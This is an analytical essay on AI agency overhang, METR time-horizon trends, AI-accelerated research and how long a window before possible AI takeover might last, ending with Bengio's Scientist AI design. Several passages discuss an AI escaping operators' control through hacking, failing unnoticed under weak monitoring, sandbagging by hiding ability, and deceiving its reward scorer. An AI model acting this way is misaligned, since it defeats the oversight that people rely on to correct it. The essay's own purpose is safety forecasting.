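In March 2024, METR published an early measurement of how much training and scaffolding could each add to a model's performance as an agent. It tested several versions of GPT-4 on 195 fairly easy agent tasks. Some involved repairing a server or copying a simple game. In others, the agent had to keep a program running while a second program tried to shut it down.

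GPT-4's base model scored about 5% in a simple scaffold that let it run commands. The version OpenAI released in June 2023 scored about 30% in the same scaffold. METR estimated that OpenAI's post-training, the training that follows text prediction, added 26 percentage points. Replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold raised the score by about as much.

METR then gave the agent tools for editing files, browsing the web and looking at images. It also trained a second model on 8,947 human ratings of possible actions, so that the agent could propose eight actions at each step and take the one with the highest predicted rating. Together, these changes raised the score by another 8 points, to about 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant. AutoGPT did noticeably worse than even METR's simplest scaffold.

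These results support the warning about training much better than the warning about scaffolds. But the 26-point gain is probably an overestimate, because METR spent only a day or two finding good prompts for the base model and chose some of the tasks after seeing that a GPT-4 agent could do them. Some of the gain may also have come from teaching the model to follow instructions rather than to plan.

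The 8 points could easily be an underestimate of what was possible. METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service, which trained the model on examples and did not offer reinforcement learning. METR expected that there was still substantial room for improvement.

Companies began releasing reasoning models in late 2024, and one of Alfour's readers took their success as evidence that training had left a lot of ability unused. In early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It projected that growth would slow once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing power, which suggests that developers were benefiting temporarily from a method they had underused.

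Over two years, tenfold growth a year multiplies the time horizon by 100, compared with nine for threefold growth. If an overhang explains the whole difference, training released enough agency to make the horizon about 11 times longer than it would have been on the old trend. That is a large effect, but it took a couple of years. Better pretraining, more hardware and other improvements presumably contributed too, so the overhang's share may be much smaller.

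### How much is left in models trained as agents

A model that has already learned to act as an agent should gain less from a new scaffold. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested this by comparing two commercial coding scaffolds, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, with METR's own general-purpose scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. Anthropic and OpenAI had optimised their scaffolds for their own models. ReAct lets the model take an action, see the result and act again. Triframe has copies of the model suggest several actions and rate them before it carries one out.

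The commercial scaffolds, Claude Code and Codex, were no better. When METR repeatedly resampled its results at random, Claude Opus 4.5 had a longer time horizon with Claude Code than with ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and GPT-5 had a longer one with Codex than with Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Giving Opus 4.5 four times as much text to work with in Claude Code barely changed its horizon.

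The agents' mistakes suggest why. In one run, Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan, found at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. In others, it could query a function only a limited number of times and wasted most of those queries on a script that didn't print the answers. A to-do list doesn't help much with errors like these. However, people mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively, checking the work as they go, so a test without a human user may understate the tools' performance.

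METR also found no jump when it tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model for long coding tasks. It estimated the model's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 minutes to almost six hours, and described this as an improvement in line with the existing trend.

Scaffolds seem to matter more on much larger projects. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (April 2026; SWE means software engineering), Greenblatt wrote that the overhang on very large tasks was somewhat bigger than he had thought. He had built a scaffold that let AI agents give one another work, and tried it on two software projects that he estimated would each take 3 to 30 years of human labour. The agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on them. Greenblatt spent an hour or two writing instructions at the start and sometimes had to remind the agents to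 keep going.

He estimated that public models had a 50% time horizon of between a month and several years on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. That is around 20 times their horizon on METR's tasks, when he had expected about four times. He attributes most of the difference to the tasks. An agent can write tests for a program, run them, fix whatever fails and repeat this for weeks, so one bad decision rarely ruins the project. He thinks a good scaffold becomes quite important when a task would fill at least a third of the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once.

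A reader who replied to *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* thought the very long tasks had gone well mainly because they were easy to divide and delegate. The reader did not expect equally good results on work that would be hard to split among a huge team whose members each knew little about the whole. Taking control might include some work that divides easily, such as searching thousands of computers for security flaws, but it would also require decisions that depend on how the whole plan is going. The months of software work are therefore weak evidence that a scaffold could supply the rest of what a takeover needs.

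The biggest recent effects of a scaffold come from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. OpenAI was puzzled when its GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official scaffold deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The scaffold also dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped messages with summaries, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

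ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, found an even larger difference with a later model. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's best score was 62.7% in the standard scaffold and 99.9% in one that used OpenAI's memory features. With little reasoning, the scores were 17.5% and 98.0%. With the memory features and its highest reasoning setting, the model needed fewer moves than the typical human player on 96% of levels.

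These are large gains in exploring and planning, and they required no new training. But the model had learned to work with this kind of memory, and OpenAI already used the same settings in ChatGPT and Codex, so the standard scaffold tested the model without settings that ordinary users had. A poor test can hide agency that already exists. A government that relied on the official July score would have thought GPT-5.6 Sol almost helpless in an unfamiliar situation, and might have lost some of the warning that makes route A attractive. However, as ARC Prize points out, the games have fixed rules and definite endings, so a near-perfect score doesn't mean that the model could run a long project in the real world.

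Small computing budgets can hide ability as well. The UK AI Security Institute found that agents' success on its narrow cybersecurity tasks rose steadily with the computing power allowed per task, and that about 8% of the tasks were solved only at higher budgets. Its earlier report, summarised in techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, found that giving models better access to tools through a scaffold also consistently improved their cybersecurity results. These findings matter more for the window than results from puzzle games, because breaking into computers could help an AI escape its operators' control.

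One of Alfour's readers guessed that with vast spending on computing power, a current model might match what a model 6 to 12 months newer could do in ordinary use. If time horizons grow tenfold a year, the current model's horizon would become roughly three to ten times longer. The same reader thought this overhang had shrunk or stayed about the same since GPT-4, because reinforcement learning had already brought out much of the ability that was easy to reach. Alfour replied that the overhang had shrunk in some ways and grown in others, and that people consistently underestimated it.

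Readers disagreed most about work that is hard to score. Some attributed models' mistakes in running a simulated vending-machine business to a lack of effort by companies, which earn far more from coding agents and put much more work into them. Others thought the models were simply worse at such tasks. To limit the uncertainty, the reader who saw little growth in the overhang suggested cautiously assuming that, with enough effort, a model could do messy work as well as it does the tasks it has trained on. Another objected that this would not strongly guarantee safety, because a model might hold back ability in ways that look like ordinary failure.

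Another reader proposed asking whether the best models from 6, 12 or 18 months earlier could match current ones if people got everything possible out of them. Giving an old model the newest scaffolds and a large budget would test this and measure the overhang directly, at least for scaffolds. Few people have a reason to spend months on the experiment, because a better model will usually be available before they finish.

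Greenblatt's experience in 2026 suggests that agents now often lack good judgement rather than the ability to keep a plan going. They chose poor research ideas, set the wrong priorities and considered bad work good. He thinks that this judgement improves mainly through pretraining or reinforcement learning in the same field, and that it is improving much more slowly than agents' general abilities. If so, the order that worried people in 2023, with skill first and agency later, has partly reversed. The scaffolds and the training for long tasks already exist, and developers could apply them to a model with much better judgement as soon as they had pretrained one.

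## Estimating how long the window lasts

Time horizons make it possible to put a rough figure on the length of the window. Let H1 be the horizon at which AI becomes useful enough to open the window, H2 the horizon at which AI could take control despite the safeguards in place, and d the number of months the horizon takes to double. If d stays the same throughout, then:

window = d × log2(H2 / H1)

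The base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the two thresholds is the number of doublings between them. Suppose the window opens when AI can complete a 40-hour week of skilled work and closes when it can complete a 2,000-hour year. These thresholds are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones. The second is 50 times the first, or about 5.6 doublings. If each doubling takes seven months, roughly the average from 2019 to 2025, the window lasts about 40 months. If each takes 3.6 months, closer to the pace in 2026, it lasts about 20 months.

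Because the formula uses the number of doublings, even a large error in a threshold has a limited effect on the estimate. If AI needed a horizon of 20,000 hours to take control, the window at the faster pace would last 32 months instead of 20. If 200 hours were enough, it would last 8 months.

The formula puts skill and agency on one scale, so Wentworth's objection applies to it. The formula can still roughly reflect differences between training methods. A method that builds agency quickly makes d smaller. A method that builds skill without much agency may let AI become useful at a short horizon, which lowers H1 and lengthens the window.

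### If each doubling comes faster

So far the pace of progress has stayed constant. But AI can speed up the research that produces more capable AI, which creates a capabilities feedback loop. If each doubling takes a fraction r of the time the previous one took, then n doublings take:

d × (1 − r^n) / (1 − r)

If the first doubling takes 3.6 months (d = 3.6) and each later doubling takes 90% as long as the one before it (r = 0.9), the second takes 3.2 months and the third takes 2.9. The window then shrinks from 20 months to about 16. If r is 0.8, it shrinks to about 13.

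Taken literally, the formula also implies infinitely many doublings in a finite time, which is three years when r is 0.9. Real progress would reach some limit first, such as the supply of chips, so the formula can only describe progress before that point.

Safeguards lengthen the window by raising H2. If better monitoring raised the horizon an AI needs to take control from 2,000 hours to 4,000, the window would lengthen by one doubling. The number of months this adds would depend on how fast AI is improving by then.

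| First doubling | Each later doubling | Length of window | Time gained by doubling H2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | as long as the last | 40 months | 7 months |
| 3.6 months | as long as the last | 20 months | 3.6 months |
| 3.6 months | 90% as long | 16 months | 2 months |
| 3.6 months | 80% as long | 13 months | 1 month |

To keep the window open indefinitely, people would have to double H2 as often as AI doubled its horizon. They might manage that for a while if the horizon doubled every seven months, but if it doubled every month, they would hardly have installed one safeguard before they needed the next.

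### How METR measures time horizons

In METR's tests, the length of a task is normally the average time taken by the people who succeeded, as ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, explains. To find a model's horizon, METR fits a curve on which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. A simple curve of this kind is:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / H)^b)

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, b sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer, and H is the model's 50% horizon, the value of t at which p is one half.

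Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report the latest measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours. If the pace held, public models would pass the illustrative 40-hour threshold in January 2027.

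The pace depends on which years go into the calculation. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. With the illustrative thresholds, these would give windows of about 36, 24 and 16 months. The 89-day figure is based on the fewest models, but it may be the best guide to current methods, since reasoning models appeared only in late 2024.

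### Why the horizons do not locate the thresholds

A 50% chance of success may be the wrong standard for both thresholds. If b in the formula is 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about seven hours, and 99% of the time on tasks of 16 minutes. A system that finds a proof once in a hundred attempts can be very useful to a mathematician, because a computer can discard the 99 failures. The window for mathematics can therefore open well before the 50% horizon reaches the length of the work.

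The success rate an AI would need before attempting a takeover depends on how well it is monitored. It might need a very high rate if one failure would lead its operators to shut it down, but a lower rate might be enough if it could fail many times without anyone noticing. A single horizon figure can't account for this difference.

METR's horizons also come from work that software can check, and AI is weaker at work that requires judgement. Kinniment and colleagues included some work of this second kind in their November update. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six leading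 models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. It warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check. This pattern would shorten the window if safety research depends on judgement and a takeover depends mostly on hacking, but would lengthen it if a takeover requires the judgement that AI lacks.

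The gap between tests and real work may be very large. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the time horizons expected from METR's trend with what OpenAI and Google report about AI on their own research work. At 80% success, the expected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months if each doubling takes 3.6 months.

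Naam's comparison is a good reason to doubt that AI with a 27-hour horizon can do 27 hours of ordinary research, but it has less effect on the length of the window. If real work lags behind the tests by 18 months at both thresholds, the window opens and closes 18 months later and lasts just as long. For the window to last longer, horizons on real work would also have to grow more slowly. Naam finds slower growth at OpenAI between June and October 2026, but four months is a short period for estimating a trend.

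Changes to the set of tasks make the figures hard to compare over time. In its January revision, METR added 73 tasks and removed 15. The estimated horizon fell by 57% for one version of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5, although neither model had changed. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had to estimate the times for the rest.

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) of METR describes how models became too good for the tasks used to measure their time horizons. In January, she had predicted that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. By early March, METR had already put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a range from 5.3 to 66. That range covers 3.6 doublings, or 13 months of progress at the current pace. METR's November figure of 27 hours isn't directly comparable to Cotra's forecast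 of 24, because the new tasks are harder.

The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler reanalysed the data, allowing for failed human attempts and for uncertainty about how long the tasks take, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A consistent error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between one person and another, could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, which is about four months of progress at the current pace. The doubling time would also be wrong if METR tended to recruit stronger people for the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

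Some doublings may also be harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve to 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. For tasks between two and 30 minutes long, length made almost no difference to how difficult they were for AI systems. Increasing the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models passed through the easy range between 2023 and early 2025, so some of the fast growth in those years may reflect this feature of the tasks. Above 30 minutes, the relationship between length and difficulty is close to the one METR assumes. Nobody has enough data to say whether it holds up to 2,000 hours.

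Some forecasters have tried to set a threshold anyway. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wanted to know when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), published in April, reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had lowered the 80% time horizon he thought this would require from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He estimates that the horizon doubles every four months, so this change alone brings the milestone forward by about six months.

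By August the group had become less confident in this method. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that it was unclear which horizon corresponded to the milestone, or whether any finite horizon did. They now prefer to estimate how much AI speeds up software engineers and extrapolate from how quickly that speedup is doubling. The threshold for taking control will be even harder to find than the one for replacing programmers, because people can observe programmers' work every day.

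### How much AI speeds up AI research

Whether d keeps shrinking depends mainly on how much AI contributes to its own development. There was little public evidence about this until November 2026, when METR published a study of Anthropic based on unusual access to the company. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the study found that AI capabilities at Anthropic had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and saw no bottleneck that would stop it from continuing.

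Outsiders can't check much of this. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because that evidence might help other developers. METR also warns that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

If AI has doubled the pace of AI progress, it must have sped up researchers by more than that, because they improve only the software, and progress also depends on computing power. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats AI capability as the computing power used in training multiplied by how efficiently the software uses it. If software used to account for between half and two-thirds of progress, and computing power is still growing at the same rate, software would have to improve 2.5 to three times as fast to double the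 total. Cotra uses two to three times because it is uncertain how much of the acceleration comes from AI.

Software progress depends on computing power for experiments as well as on labour. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so that the pace of progress varies with the square root of each. With the same number of chips, doubling the pace then requires four times the labour, and tripling it requires nine times. Because the easiest improvements come first, sustaining a faster pace also takes more and more labour. Cotra therefore guesses that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive, as if they experienced ten days for every day that passes outside. Anthropic's staff informally report a similar gain, of twelve times.

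METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a small experiment that measured one part of the effect. Researchers randomly assigned people to work with Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The experiment compares two AI models, so it doesn't show how much either helps compared with working alone. It also covers a single task with a clear measure of success, which is the kind of work AI does best.

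Even with this help, people had an important role. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's strongest models, in September 2026 and thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

The blogger nostalgebraist has a less alarming explanation for the acceleration at Anthropic, which is that the company may have had the same one-time gain from reinforcement learning as OpenAI, only later. In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Coding agents were not good enough then to have caused the speedup. Anthropic's progress did not speed up until late 2025.

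If nostalgebraist is right, d has shrunk once and may not shrink further. The public data fit both explanations, but METR's deserves more weight because METR has seen evidence for it that nostalgebraist hasn't.

### Whether the speed-up can feed on itself

Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought asks whether AI progress would keep accelerating even if nobody added any chips, a scenario called a software intelligence explosion. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) breaks the feedback loop into three stages. More capable AI supplies more research labour. More labour increases total research effort, though perhaps less than proportionally, because experiments also need chips. More effort produces more capable AI, though each improvement may be harder to find than the last.

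These stages determine r, the time each doubling takes divided by the time the previous one took. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one doubling of AI's ability multiplies research labour by 2.25. If labour and computing power matter equally and the number of chips stays fixed, total effort is multiplied by the square root of 2.25, or 1.5. If the next doubling needs 1.35 times as much effort as the last, r is 1.35 ÷ 1.5, or 0.9, so the doubling will take 90% as long. If it needs 1.8 times as much effort, r is 1.2, so it will take 20% longer, and progress will slow even though AI keeps getting better at research.

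After METR's assessment, Davidson thought the first of these links was much stronger than he had believed, because a moderate improvement in AI had produced a lot of extra labour. He thought the last link was a little stronger, because some recent progress came from reinforcement learning rather than greater effort. He notes that a sceptic who doubts that AI supplied the labour needs another explanation for the acceleration, most likely that progress is easier than it seemed.

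He was least certain about the middle link. Progress had doubled in speed without a matching increase in chips, which counts against the view of some economists that a shortage of one input always cancels out a surplus of another. But a shortage of computing power could still slow progress later. Some improvements to algorithms may also appear only in larger training runs, in which case researchers could not find them without more chips, however fast they worked.

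Software progress can nearly double and then stall. Suppose researchers spend half their time thinking and programming and the other half waiting for experiments. If AI makes the thinking and programming 12 times as fast, and the experiments take as long as ever, a project that took 100 days now takes about 54. Software improves 1.85 times as fast. Even if the thinking and programming took no time, the project would still take 50 days, so nearly all of the possible gain has already happened.

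Under Cotra's assumptions about the share of progress that comes from software, this version would make AI as a whole improve about 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast, which is within METR's range of 1.3 to 3. We therefore can't tell from the acceleration up to October 2026 whether there is a ceiling just above it. In practice, researchers can avoid part of the delay by running smaller experiments or choosing them more carefully, and AI can help with both. Cotra's square-root rule allows for this kind of substitution, but the waiting-time example doesn't.

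### OpenAI's pretraining-loss data

METR has also analysed data on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct word or part of a word, averaged over the whole text, so lower is better.

In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on its own code that it had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. If loss is measured in natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct answer rose by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after. The acceleration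 is surprising, because each tenfold increase in computing power usually lowers loss by less than the one before.

AI-assisted research might explain the sudden improvement. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks AI could help bring a burst of new training algorithms as early as 2027. But much of the improvement may also be OpenAI catching up. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that the company had failed for two years to make larger pretraining runs work. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research paying off at once. OpenAI could then have applied everything it had learned to computing power it had already built up. If so, the new rate won't last.

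The measurement could also be misleading. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI progress, suspects that the graph's shape comes from how OpenAI measured loss. OpenAI admits that it used only a small amount of text. Mowshowitz doubts Ord's explanation but does not rule it out. Models also split text into words and parts of words differently, which can change their scores.

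Even a reliable measure of loss would be a poor guide to agency. Kaplan (2026) published the equivalent curve for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and notes that loss leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's models show that these gains can be large. Mowshowitz points out that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years later, although GPT-5.2 was far better at long tasks. Lorica compares GPT-4o with the reasoning model o3, which had about the same loss but scored 149 on an index of capabilities, compared with 127 for GPT-4o.

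For most of that time, then, OpenAI's models gained agency through later training while their pretraining hardly improved. If pretraining is now improving quickly too, skill and agency may rise together. The poor judgement Greenblatt noticed in agents might also improve sooner than he expected, since he thinks pretraining is one of the main ways to improve it.

The wider measures of ability haven't jumped in the same way. METR's hypothesis is that models differ in how much they benefit from writing out more text before they answer, so a model with a much better loss may gain less from long reasoning than another model does (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026).

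No one can yet use a fall in training loss to estimate how many months the window will last. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. A forecaster would have to know the levels at which AI becomes superhuman and at which humans lose control of it before using a graph of training loss to estimate how far apart the two thresholds are.

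### How fast AI might go from human level to superintelligence

Forecasts of take-off cover a different stretch of progress from the window, but they are the most detailed published attempts to estimate the effect of automated research. The best known is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a fictional scenario in which a leading AI company builds enormous data centres and concentrates on making AI that is good at AI research. By early 2026 in the scenario, AI makes the company's algorithms improve 50% faster. The company goes from fully automated programming to superintelligence during 2027.

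In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (February 2026) compared the AI 2027 scenario with what had happened. Progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, which would stretch the take-off from late 2027 to mid-2029. Not counting any speed-up from automated research, they expected progress to be slower still, because computing power and the number of human researchers would grow less quickly. By July, newer data had raised the estimated pace to about 75%, at which a year of progress in the scenario would take about 16 months.

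The forecasters changed their minds again because of the METR assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the original scenario. In August, Kokotajlo had given an even chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. By November, all the forecasters in the group thought it would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed development. They define a superhuman AI researcher roughly as AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than have the best human researchers without any AI.

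Their forecast relies heavily on the assessment of one company and would be much weaker if the speed-up at Anthropic turned out to be a late gain from reinforcement learning. The group has also revised its estimates in both directions within a year, which is reasonable when evidence changes but shows how much a forecast can depend on the latest result.

Cotra reaches a similar conclusion with a simpler argument. If AI keeps making researchers more productive, and the faster progress produces AI that increases their productivity further, superintelligence arrives within a year under a naive extrapolation. Cotra calls the extrapolation naive because it assumes the acceleration compounds.

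Davidson is less convinced that the acceleration will continue. He called the evidence for it real but not overwhelming, and thought it "could go either way". Even without an explosion, he expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times as fast, and he doubts that people could cope with that. With an initial doubling time of seven months, that speedup would cut the illustrative window from 40 months to between 13 and 20.

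Another rough calculation starts from Greenblatt's estimate that getting from the best human to three standard deviations beyond would take 300 times as much computing power. If computing power and efficiency together grew tenfold a year, that increase would take about two and a half years. If automated research made progress three times as fast, it would take ten months. The tenfold figure is an assumption, and three standard deviations above the best human may be well short of superintelligence.

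Greenblatt also has some evidence that large investments in training don't necessarily cause sudden jumps. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025), written in August 2025, looks back at a year in which companies greatly expanded reinforcement learning. He had thought that models might reach an eight-hour horizon by then. Instead, horizons had doubled roughly every 135 days, about 50% faster than the historical rate, with no very large jump. Progress has sped up since, but this is still a reason not to assume that every new source of improvement will produce an explosion.

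People who expect take-off to last several years mostly think that something other than labour will hold it back. One constraint is the wait for experiments that Second Thoughts described. Another is that chip factories and power stations take years to build, and AI that works only on software can't speed that up much in the short run. Naam's figures suggest another delay, because AI that does well on tests may take much longer to become good at messy research.

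Patel's estimates have shortened since December 2025. By November 2026 he expected superintelligence by 2030, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Quickly, There's No Time*. That still leaves several years to use AI that falls short of superintelligence, but we can't infer from this forecast how much of that time would fall inside the window.

Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who proposed iterated amplification, thinks progress may soon become so rapid that AI could take over within six to 12 months, Mowshowitz reports. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow from 27 hours in November 2026 to about 86 hours in six months and about 270 in a year, or roughly two to seven working weeks. Someone who accepted Christiano's dates but expected no further acceleration would therefore have to believe that an AI with a horizon in that range could take control. Christiano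 expects progress to speed up, so the horizon he has in mind may be much longer. Developers also have unreleased models that are ahead of the public ones, and a takeover could begin with one of those.

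## Keeping superhuman AI non-agentic

All of these estimates assume that AI will keep gaining agency along with skill. Some researchers would hold agency down while skill rises. In the earlier example with invented numbers, AI becomes useful at a skill of 6 and could take control when its skill and agency add up to 15. The window lasts eighteen months if the two rise together, each by one point a year. If developers hold agency at 3, AI can't take control until its skill reaches 12, so the window lasts six years. However, anyone who took an AI with a skill of 8 and raised its agency to 7 would close the window at once.

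### How Scientist AI would work

In February 2025, a team led by Yoshua Bengio, a neural network pioneer and Turing Award winner, proposed "Scientist AI", a design for a powerful AI without agency. The design is modelled on an idealised scientist who tries to understand the world and has no stake in how things turn out.

The system has two parts. A world model generates theories that might explain the available data, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. It doesn't settle on one theory but weighs the answers that each would give:

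P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(answer | question, theory)

Suppose a factory machine keeps stopping, and the data suggest a 70% chance that a bearing is worn and a 30% chance that a sensor is faulty. Replacing the bearing would work 90% of the time if the bearing is worn and 10% of the time if the sensor is faulty. When a mechanic asks whether a new bearing will help, the system calculates a 66% chance (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1), and the mechanic decides what to do.

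Bengio and colleagues give several reasons for expecting a Scientist AI to have no goals. Its training objective doesn't depend on what it does in the world, so influencing the world doesn't improve its score. The objective also has a single best solution, which the system gets closer to with more computing power, whereas an AI trained by reward can often score well in several ways, including by deceiving whoever scores it. A Scientist AI would keep no memory from one question to the next, which would make a long plan hard to follow. Its operators could also ask about an imagined world in which the system has no influence, so that it couldn't swing an election by forecasting the result.

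People could use a Scientist AI to speed up research, including research on how to build superintelligence more safely. It could also serve as a guardrail on agents. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause various harms, and software would block the action if the risk was too high.

Research involves choosing experiments, which Yudkowsky regards as a kind of planning. Bengio and colleagues think experiments can be chosen using probabilities alone. Suppose theories A and B are equally likely. One experiment has a 90% chance of a positive result if A is true and a 10% chance if B is true, while another has a 50% chance either way. A simple calculation from the system's predictions would show that only the first can tell the theories apart. This is still a search for a useful action, but the search is only for information and ends with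 a ranked list of experiments.

### The 2026 safety case

The 2025 proposal contained no equations. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues published a mathematical version in July 2026, in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Most of them work at LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that Bengio set up to develop the design. The design's central component is now a "Predictor", which takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the Predictor assigns a probability of 0.05 to the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030.

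Before training, software would sort the data into facts and claims. Direct measurements, mathematical proofs and the results of running programs would count as facts. Almost everything else would be recorded only as something somebody said. If a bridge's owner writes that the bridge is safe, the Predictor learns only that the owner wrote this, and must infer why. Suppose it starts with a 50% probability that the bridge is safe, and that the owner would call it safe 95% of the time if it were and 60% of the time if it weren't. The owner's assurance raises the probability only to 61%. If the bridge then passed a load test that 99% of safe bridges and 5% of unsafe ones pass, the probability would rise to 97%.

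The Predictor is meant to explain, rather than imitate, text written by people who are lying or protecting themselves, so it could learn how deception works without learning to deceive.

Training also has to be "consequence-invariant", meaning developers never reward or select a Predictor because of what its answers cause. They couldn't even choose between two finished versions based on which had forecast better in use.

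Bengio and colleagues show what this rules out in a toy world where an object moves left or right along a line, influenced by the Predictor's published forecasts. The toy world looks the same when mirrored about its centre, so any pull the Predictor exerts towards a point on the right must come with an equal pull towards the matching point on the left. The Predictor therefore can't steer the object to one chosen point away from the centre. It could still steer the object to the centre, because mirroring leaves that point in place. How far the protection extends in a real situation depends on how many such symmetries the situation has, which Bengio and colleagues don't analyse.

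Ordinary software around the Predictor decides whether to release each answer. It asks how much the release would raise the odds of an event H that the designers have defined as harmful:

Δ = logit P(H | release) − logit P(H | withhold), where logit p = ln(p / (1 − p))

In one of LawZero's examples, a user asks whether a procedure would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor gives the procedure a 55% chance of working and estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm. If the chance of harm without an answer were 0.1%, Δ would be about 6.1. The software withholds the answer if Δ reaches a limit the designers set.

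Training may stop before the Predictor's probabilities are right, and some of the wrong Predictors could be dangerous. Bengio and colleagues count a Predictor as dangerous if using it, even behind the guardrail, would raise the log-odds of H by more than a set amount. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the following holds at every step of training:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

They group randomly initialised Predictors by training error. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the chance of ending up with a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

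The proof's value depends almost entirely on whether C and R are small, and nobody can compute either directly. The argument for a small R is that great harm requires many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine a mental-health chatbot whose guardrail might have to miss 100 dangerous messages to each of 100 users before those users were harmed. If 1% of Predictors made any particular error, and the errors were independent, only one in 10^20,000 would make all 10,000 errors.

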